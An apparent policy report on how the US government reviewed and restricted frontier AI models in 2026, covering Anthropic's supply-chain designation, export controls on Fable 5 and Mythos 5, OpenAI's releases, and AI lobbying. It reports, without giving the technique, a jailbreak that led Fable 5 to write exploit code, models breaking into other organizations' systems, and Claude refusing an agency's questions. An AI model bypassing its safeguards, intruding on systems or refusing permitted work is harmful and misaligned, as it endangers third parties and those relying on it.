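Secrecy may also disadvantage smaller developers. According to Semafor, companies that officials didn't brief may stay out because they know too little about the review. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Most of these companies lose little for now because they have no model that would qualify. A start-up whose next model might cross the threshold is worse off, because it has to plan a launch around rules it hasn't seen, while competing with larger companies that have read them.

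### What "voluntary" means to a federal contractor

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the review a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, went further and said that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a national security risk. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces."

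Companies that sell to the government have the most to lose by declining the review. By mid-August the administration had not publicly confirmed any link between the review and federal funding or contracts, according to Campus Technology. But earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over its models' safeguards, which barred the military and organizations working with it from using the company's products. Although that dispute was not about the review, a developer with large defence contracts would probably consider it when deciding whether to submit a model.

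The administration replies mainly by pointing to the clause in section 3 that rules out mandatory licensing. Companies have also won concessions, including the one on A/B tests, which would have been unlikely if they were simply taking orders. Some companies want a review. Just before the August meeting, OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for a national framework with "defined criteria, timelines, and a process" for releasing models safely and quickly. A large developer might reasonably prefer a predictable 30 days to a sudden export restriction.

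Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, nevertheless told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". That overstates the order's effect on a company with no federal business, which can decline the review and release its model, although export controls remain a threat. The description is more accurate for a federal contractor, because the government might make participation a condition of its contracts. The licensing clause does not clearly forbid this, since a company that refused would lose only the sale and could still release its model.

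## Who decided when the government acted on particular models and companies?

In 2026 the government acted against Anthropic twice and was involved in two OpenAI releases. The Pentagon barred Anthropic from its contracts in March. In June, Commerce put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI then submitted its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, for government review before releasing it in September. A cabinet secretary signed a legal instrument in each Anthropic case. OpenAI acted on a request for GPT-5.6 and volunteered GPT-6 Astra for review, so fewer documents show who decided what.

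### The Pentagon's terms and Anthropic's

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted a new contract that would let it use Anthropic's Claude models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out using them to control autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

The Pentagon's wording already excluded illegal uses, so Anthropic's exemptions would have mattered only for legal ones. The two sides were arguing about whether a supplier may set limits stricter than the law. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon said it feared losing lives if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. That worry is reasonable, though a customer who has it can also buy from another supplier.

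On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. He used 10 U.S.C. 3252, which protects national security systems from adversaries, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which lets agencies exclude a risky supplier from contracts and subcontracts. The administration also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. Herrera and Nolan write that no US business had been labeled a supply-chain risk before.

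Axios reported that Hegseth had been open about his disdain for Anthropic, so the decision he signed was probably his own. But he could not give orders to other departments, so the government-wide ban must have had White House backing. Hostility to the company also extended beyond the Pentagon. Sacks had accused it the previous October of using fear to capture its regulators.

Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, while the company was fighting the government in court. According to Axios, both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the rest of their relationship. The meeting improved Anthropic's standing with the White House but did not change the designation.

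### Two statutes, two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations separately in a California district court and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in the California case. She found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order permanently blocks the measures but leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* in the newsletter Popular AI (2026).

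On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the designation.

Section 3252 defines the risk as what an "adversary" might do to a system, while FASCSA's definition covers "any person" who might sabotage or manipulate it, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority concluded that FASCSA requires no hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought it requires the same kind of bad motive as section 3252 and would have ruled for Anthropic.

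There was little technical evidence against Claude. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, though Anthropic later resolved such problems. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed ClaudeGov, the version it sells to agencies. The majority was satisfied that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

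The judges could accept so little because they asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour. They also treated as harmless the Pentagon's failure to follow the procedures FASCSA requires before an exclusion. On this reading, many software companies could qualify as risks, since they too send out updates and attach terms of use. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* similarly concludes that the law could now reach domestic suppliers whose restrictions hinder the government.

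The rulings also conflict on why Hegseth acted. Lin found that he was punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly. On the same basic facts, the D.C. Circuit majority found that he was responding to the company's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy. Both could be partly right, because Anthropic refused the term and criticized the Pentagon during the same dispute.

By 13 November Anthropic had challenged the appeals ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The FASCSA designation was still in force then and probably remained so in early December, while the California injunction continued to block the other designation. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to the Mondaq analysis.

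### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Officials were considering export controls on Anthropic before anyone had reported a problem with Fable 5. In the spring the company gave the government a list of 111 trusted organizations that would get access to Mythos, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China, according to a Washington Post report summarized by Herrera and Nolan. News accounts suggested that the firm was SK Telecom, which denied any such ties.

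The administration threatened export controls over that customer, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the customer's access without needing a threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypasses its safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent about it.

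Accounts conflict on how that conversation came about. Herrera and Nolan's sources familiar with Amazon said Jassy was already on a scheduled call with the White House about something else when officials encouraged him to speak to Bessent. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes Amazon calling officials to share a report and adds that at least five other companies also called.

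Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it would prefer an account in which it did not intend to report its partner. But if five other companies were also calling, Jassy's warning was less decisive than many headlines implied.

Friday's events are also in dispute. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and offered no details of the threat. According to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, officials told Politico that they had spent hours "begging" the company to work with them. Sacks said the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

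These versions conflict less than they seem to. Amodei was arguing that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models could do the same things. Officials who believed they had an emergency could easily have taken that as a refusal.

Anthropic also said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Two days before Axios reported that claim, a source close to the company had told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government had not objected. This weaker account is more believable because the June order had created no power to approve a release and officials had not yet written the voluntary framework.

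Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived shortly after 5 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. A US official later told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Amodei called Lutnick to warn that the letter would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that is accurate, the restriction on foreigners was a means of shutting the models down for everyone. Export law does not let Commerce stop Americans from using an American product at home, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell American users from foreign ones.

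### The legal instrument

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, according to Just Security. This letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, or giving any foreign person access to it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

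He cited two sources of authority, both described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert said Commerce had never used that power before, according to the Miami Herald. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows controls when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

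The second ground fits the letter badly, because a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence does not obviously justify cutting off a hospital in Britain.

Both grounds also depend on treating access to a model as an export. Fable users receive answers to their questions but never get the model's weights or code. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over such access, which suggests that it doesn't already have that power.

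Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a determined user can extract something valuable by putting huge numbers of questions to a model and training a rival model on the answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises what seems a strong objection. Programmers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

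Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on the directive.

Using an is-informed letter also concentrated the decision in the Commerce Department. When Commerce considers an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters do not need those departments' approval and that this one had no interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). Many officials took part in the calls to Anthropic, but only Lutnick had to sign the letter.

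### What the tests showed

Prompted by Amazon, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code.

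Anthropic has an interest in that result, but some outside experts agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Other security specialists wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same problem.

An administration official gave Axios a different reason for singling out Anthropic, saying that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. This argument has some force, because a bypass that unlocks only routine work now might later unlock something worse, and that matters more in a stronger model. But Anthropic says the reported technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, and officials have not published evidence that it did.

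The government may have had other grounds. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved, although its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities.

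The timing makes Kessler's account hard to accept in full. About a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and Lutnick's letter. CAISI had apparently tested the model already and could have supplied some of the analysis, but the same department had not objected when Fable launched three days before. Most likely, the Amazon report and the earlier row over Mythos customers changed officials' minds, and the government's own tests at most supported a decision officials had nearly made.

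### Getting the models back

Technical findings mattered more in the weeks that followed. On Saturday 13 June, Lutnick and Sean Cairncross spoke with Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, and Sarah Heck, its policy chief, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Quartz (2026). Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend to show that it had already dealt with the problem. By Tuesday the talks had stalled.

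The US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's changes inadequate and that the company made further ones. Agency heads then approved them one by one. If the official is right, the testers delayed the models' return and led Anthropic to change them further.

Anthropic gave a more flattering account, writing that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It is odd that such strong safeguards needed several rounds of repair, but CAISI may have thought well of them overall and still wanted this particular gap closed. White House officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, so readers have only summaries from Anthropic and an unnamed official.

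The main fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for forbidden requests. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more of ordinary users' harmless coding requests than before.

Lutnick restored access in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, which had lasted 18 days, and Fable's users regained access the next day.

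In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models and fix them, to work with the government on security protocols for these and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce may bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments, according to *Anthropic Export Controls*, an account of Lutnick's letter by the regional site The AZB.

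Anthropic also publicly promised to give government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power. These promises largely overlap with the voluntary review in the June order. Anthropic published them on the day Commerce lifted the controls, when it probably had less freedom to refuse than developers are meant to have under the order.

### Who swayed the June decisions

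Quartz reported that Trump personally authorized the restriction and picked Lutnick to coordinate the response. The official who spoke to Axios also said that Lutnick had called Amodei at Trump's direction. Nobody in the accounts above has publicly contradicted this, and it is as one would expect, since a commerce secretary would be unlikely to shut down the country's best-known AI model at the time without asking the president.

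Reports differ on how much Lutnick mattered. Axios wrote that week that the dispute had restored his standing, and quoted a senior official as saying he was "fixing a problem". Transformer later attributed the outcome to a struggle among people the president listens to, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders, with Lutnick apparently mattering less. Lutnick handled the calls and wrote the letters, so he was clearly important in carrying out the government's action, but there is little sign that he started it.

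Bessent heard Jassy's warning, and according to Politico he told Amodei during one call that Amodei was making a bad decision. Later, he and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, Transformer reported. Both actions were consistent with his concern for the banks.

Bessent's prominence annoyed Cairncross, who thought Treasury had become too involved. Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough, according to Axios. A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together.

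Sacks's influence is the hardest to establish. His best-documented contribution came after the decision, when he published the administration's version of events on X and wrote that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". Transformer counts him among the people who shaped the outcome but does not describe anything he did. It reports that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council kept pushing industry-friendly demands close to Sacks's views. Defending the controls was also awkward for Sacks because he had warned about licensing in May.

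Jassy is the only business leader with a specific, reported role. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, he told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models. He probably influenced the timing of the government's action, but it is doubtful that he got the response he wanted. The government acted against only one company, and Jassy's company lost access to Fable along with everyone else.

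### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI said it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It had already shown officials what the model could do. For now, it would give the model to a small group of partners and share their details with the authorities, according to *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

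Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the request came from the White House, which was concerned about the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI did not describe a legal order, and IBTimes UK's *GPT-5.6 Rollout Delayed* noted that the company had not publicly explained the exact security concerns. Two weeks earlier, an administration official had told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. GPT-5.6 appears to be the first new model officials applied that rule to.

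OpenAI described the arrangement differently in public and in private. It announced that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which would still let the company choose its customers. But The Information reported that Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (relayed in McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). Needing that approval would mean OpenAI could not choose its customers on its own.

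Altman's memo is probably the more reliable account. He wrote on X that extensive testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government "picking the customers". That complaint makes little sense if officials were only being kept informed. The index of withheld records from the Protect Democracy lawsuit also supports the memo, since the first message about "cleared" partners dates from 25 June, the day Altman's memo was written.

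Developers sent their customer lists to Cairncross's office, so his staff probably handled OpenAI's customer names. This inference is uncertain because the index covers messages to several developers, and the earliest messages might concern Anthropic's partners instead.

OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step and argued that they should not become permanent. In July, after OpenAI had complied, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" against those that did not follow the June order's path. OpenAI had good reason to accept even before he said this, because Anthropic's experience had already shown that the bureau had such tools.

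At the start of July, GPT-5.6 was still on hold and OpenAI was having daily technical discussions with the government, according to Axios. Transformer reported that officials later approved the release and that CAISI again played only a minor role. The vulnerabilities that the British AI Security Institute found probably led to changes in the model, but it is unknown whether any test affected the release date.

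### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the only one of the four cases in which the developer is known to have used the review framework that officials finished at the end of July. The main evidence is Altman's statement about submitting the model. That statement also makes it likely that CAISI and its British counterpart saw Astra before release.

The NSA very probably received the model too, since its director decides which models the review covers. The roles of Treasury and CISA, if any, are unclear.

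It is also unclear whether the government asked for any limit on who could use Astra first. The records index lists messages about cleared partners up to 17 September, after Astra's release, so some may concern Astra. But a limited launch would not by itself show that officials had demanded one. Anthropic restricted the first Mythos model in April on its own initiative, before the June order, and OpenAI could have had similar reasons to be careful.

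Altman called the review "productive", in sharp contrast to his complaint about GPT-5.6. Perhaps a written framework made the process easier. But the government could still make his next launch difficult, so his praise is weak evidence of how the review went.

### The signature and the decision

The table separates the restriction of Anthropic's models from their return, because different people and different evidence seem to have mattered at each stage.

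| Case | Formal decision-maker and power | Reported decision-maker | Evidence for the reported role | Did technical findings change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's designation, March | Hegseth, under two procurement statutes | Hegseth; the administration for the government-wide ban | Court rulings; press reports | Probably not; the dispute began over contract terms |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Lutnick, under export control law | Trump, after Jassy's warning to Bessent | Unnamed official; press reports | Amazon's report did; the effect of government tests is disputed |
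| Return of both models, 26 June to 1 July | Lutnick, by two further letters | Lutnick, with pressure from Bessent and Wiles and approval from agency heads | Unnamed official; press reports | Yes, if CAISI and the NSA demanded further fixes as reported |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | OpenAI, with no known legal order | White House; the National Cyber Director's office probably cleared customers | OpenAI's statement; leaked memo; index of records | Unknown |
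| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI, through the voluntary review | Unknown | Altman's statement covers only the submission | Unknown |

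## How do AI company leaders influence government decisions?

Leaders of AI companies can try to persuade officials directly. They can also influence what officials know about a model, who gets those officials' jobs, and the consequences politicians face for opposing the industry. Federal law requires companies to report their lobbying and political groups to report most of their donors, so those channels have the best records. Phone calls and private comments on draft rules leave almost no records, though in 2026 they seem to have mattered more.

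### What experts thought in 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews held in January and February of that year with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and a foundation. Most of the interviewees were American, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

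| Channel | Interviews, of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding or equipping the researchers officials rely on |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or releasing flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to executives' prestige or expertise |
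| Media capture | 7 | Shaping press coverage |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours |

The counts reflect what these experts had noticed, and the table may have prompted some of their answers. The counts can't show whether any channel changed a decision. The low count for donations is also out of date, because the industry's largest election fund started only in August 2025.

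### Meetings and gifts

On 3 December 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, discussed export controls with Trump. He then met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, without the Democrats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). OpenAI's Sam Altman held meetings on Capitol Hill on 3 June 2026, the day after Trump signed the June order, according to the German news site Golem.

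Officials have good reason to hold such meetings, since few people outside the companies know as much about the products. But a meeting shows only that someone had access. The phone calls before the cancelled signing in May are better evidence of influence, because the president changed his plans within hours.

Huang testified in December 2026 that he had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Neither proves that he got anything in return. The ballroom gift alone was more than ten times what Nvidia reported spending on lobbying in its record quarter, so lobbying filings leave out most of the money.

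### Comments on drafts

White House officials consulted a range of industry executives while writing the order that Trump declined to sign in May, Mint reported. They also showed the largest developers a draft of the August review framework and exempted A/B tests at the developers' request, a concession that outsiders know about only through the press.

Agencies that make binding rules usually have to work more openly. They publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone, and must consider those comments before issuing the final rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They looked for signs of "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by supplying large amounts of technical material that officials struggle to assess.

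They found little sign of it in the comments alone. Comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of equal length. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies leave some of the formal argument to the associations that represent them.

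This is useful evidence about public comments, but they may not be the most important channel. A company that can call the White House has little need to support a public comment with footnotes. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review also found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they referred to comments. Neither of the main decisions of 2026 depended on public comments. One was an executive order, which doesn't require them, and the other was the August framework, which is secret.

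### Control of models and information

AI developers decide who sees an unreleased model and how much to tell them about it. In April 2026, Anthropic chose the roughly 50 organizations that first received Mythos, and officials learned what the model could do partly from Anthropic. The legal paper *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, and that in AI those with expertise are often the dominant companies, which have a stake in what policymakers decide.

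Companies can use this advantage by disclosing less. One of Wei's interviewees cited GPT-4, about which OpenAI published less than it had about earlier models. Other interviewees described companies that promoted responsible uses of AI to make regulation look unnecessary.

Much of the research done outside technology companies is not fully independent of them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that most academic computer scientists have at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. It also warns that a call for more evidence can be a way to delay regulation, as it was for tobacco and oil companies. The warning is fair, but some of these calls are justified because some proposed rules do rest on thin evidence.

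Developers have less control over what officials know about their models when rivals also talk to the government. In June 2026, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak for Anthropic's Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it. Officials learned something Anthropic had not told them, but they learned it from a company with its own interests.

By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was working with companies on undisclosed safety measures, while the companies offered ideas that would allow federal contracts to continue. If officials adopt remedies proposed by the companies whose models caused the incidents, they need advice from elsewhere on whether those remedies are enough.

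### Movement of staff

In 2023 the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. One of Wei's interviewees recalled that Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. Microsoft may have received two places for other reasons, but companies hire former senior aides for this kind of access.

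Under Trump, the best-known moves have been from technology investment into government, as with David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan. Some people have moved from government to industry, including Sean Cooksey, formerly Vance's counsel, who analysed the June order for the lobbying firm BGR.

An official's former employer can also be a handicap. Collin Burns reportedly lost his job at CAISI because he had once worked at Anthropic, while Sacks received waivers for investments he still held. Conflict-of-interest rules are supposed to apply equally to an administration's friends and opponents.

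Wei's interviewees disagreed about how much staff movement mattered in 2024. Some expected it to grow once AI rules existed, because the people who wrote the first rules would have contacts worth paying for. Companies also hire according to who is in power. Lau and colleagues reported that Nvidia sought Democratic lobbyists after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026.

### Federal lobbying

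The figures below come from companies' quarterly federal lobbying disclosures, as reported by Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Quartz (2026), Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

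| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million in the third quarter | Top technology spender in the first quarter |
| Google | $3.6 million in the third quarter | Regularly above $3 million a quarter |
| Nvidia | About $6 million in the year | $2.15 million in the third quarter |
| Anthropic | About $3.1 million in the year | $1.6 million, $1.97 million and $2.11 million in the first three quarters |
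| OpenAI | More than $1.1 million in the first half (inferred from later growth) | $1 million, $1.2 million and $1.53 million in the first three quarters |

Meta and Google still spend more on lobbying than the AI developers, but their lobbying also covers privacy, taxes and content moderation. Anthropic spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of 2023, its first year as a registered lobbyist, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Three years later it was spending about 40 times that.

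Reports of Nvidia's lobbying spending conflict. Infobae puts its total for the first nine months of 2026 at $6.04 million and says its third quarter was 53.5% above its second. Together these imply about $2.5 million in the first quarter, but UA.News, relaying The Verge, says the third quarter was Nvidia's first above $2 million. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put third-quarter spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at $7.5 million, although the companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. More likely, the larger totals include spending that the filings leave out, such as payments to outside lobbying firms.

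Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026). Lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work across all clients in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

The filings also list the topics each company lobbied on. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lobbied on cyber evaluations of frontier models, safety oversight, copyright, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Anthropic's topics included children's online safety, chip export controls, data centres' electricity costs, and Trump's order on the term "super intelligence". Nvidia's included export controls and quantum computing.

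Lobbying filings don't show which side a company took on each provision or whether it got what it wanted, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that companies were lobbying as much to deter regulation as to win government support for their growth. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which repeats her comment, adds that rules on releasing new models became a higher priority after the action against Fable.

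### Money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The largest one devoted to AI, Leading the Future, raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz accounted for $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for another $50 million, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. They wanted to elect candidates of either party who would replace differing state AI laws with a single national framework.

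Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, to support candidates who favour more government oversight of AI. That figure comes from election records cited in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Because Anthropic and OpenAI's president paid for opposing campaigns, it is misleading to say that "the AI industry" wanted one outcome from the election.

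The main test of Leading the Future's election spending was the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which, as passed by the legislature, required AI companies with over $100 million in revenue to publish security protocols and report serious incidents. Think Big, a committee that gets most of its money from Leading the Future, spent over $8 million against him. He lost and blamed AI "oligarchs".

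Leading the Future did worse in November. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, including Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, whom its network had supported with over $2 million. According to a WIRED report relayed in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, the group spent most of its money on candidates who were expected to win anyway, so its overall win rate is a poor measure of its influence. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI, spent over $1 million against each of two candidates, and both lost, according to the same article.

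The Straits Times' *US midterms* suggests that heavy spending by the AI and crypto industries and Elon Musk may have energized their opponents in some races, though Republicans did badly across the country and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran as well as technology. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* had already argued in October 2025 that there was little evidence the crypto industry's super PAC, the model for Leading the Future, had swung races.

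But the money can influence policy even if it swings few races. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers out of supporting AI safety rules. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might well decide against sponsoring a similar bill. No one has measured this effect, and it may have weakened now that so many of the fund's candidates have lost.

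The White House put pressure on donors too. In October 2025, a person familiar with Trump's thinking told NBC News that it was "a slap in the face" for AI companies to fund a group that employed a Democratic strategist. The Daily Caller, citing the New York Times, reported that Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation in September 2026. He might have changed his mind about the cause or only about the group's chances.

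### Nvidia and chip sales to China

Nvidia's case is unusually well documented. The company wants to sell more chips, and by December 2025 the administration had already moved toward its position. In May the administration reversed Biden-era limits on chip exports to many countries. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue, which gave the government a financial interest in the sales it was supposed to regulate.

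Huang argued that export restrictions had not slowed Chinese AI, and that Chinese customers would refuse deliberately weakened chips. The administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers after Huang had lobbied for months, and in the same month that he met with Trump.

Huang very probably helped win approval for the chip sales. The president listened to him, and he got the specific thing he asked for. But Sacks was making a similar case inside the White House, and the administration had been loosening chip controls for months, so it might have approved the sales without Huang.

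The Commerce Department then approved about two dozen Chinese companies as H200 buyers or server assemblers. According to a New York Times investigation summarized by Lau and colleagues, some had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. Tencent got approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000, and the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. Although Huang had won the policy, no buyer had received any of the approved chips by May 2026, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China.

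Commerce agents spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, had smuggled chips to China. The Times reported that the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025 after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. The timing looks suspicious, but the transfer may not have been a favour to Nvidia, because Justice can bring criminal charges and Commerce can't. House Democrats are also investigating an unproven allegation that Nvidia holdings associated with Howard Lutnick's family affected his decisions.

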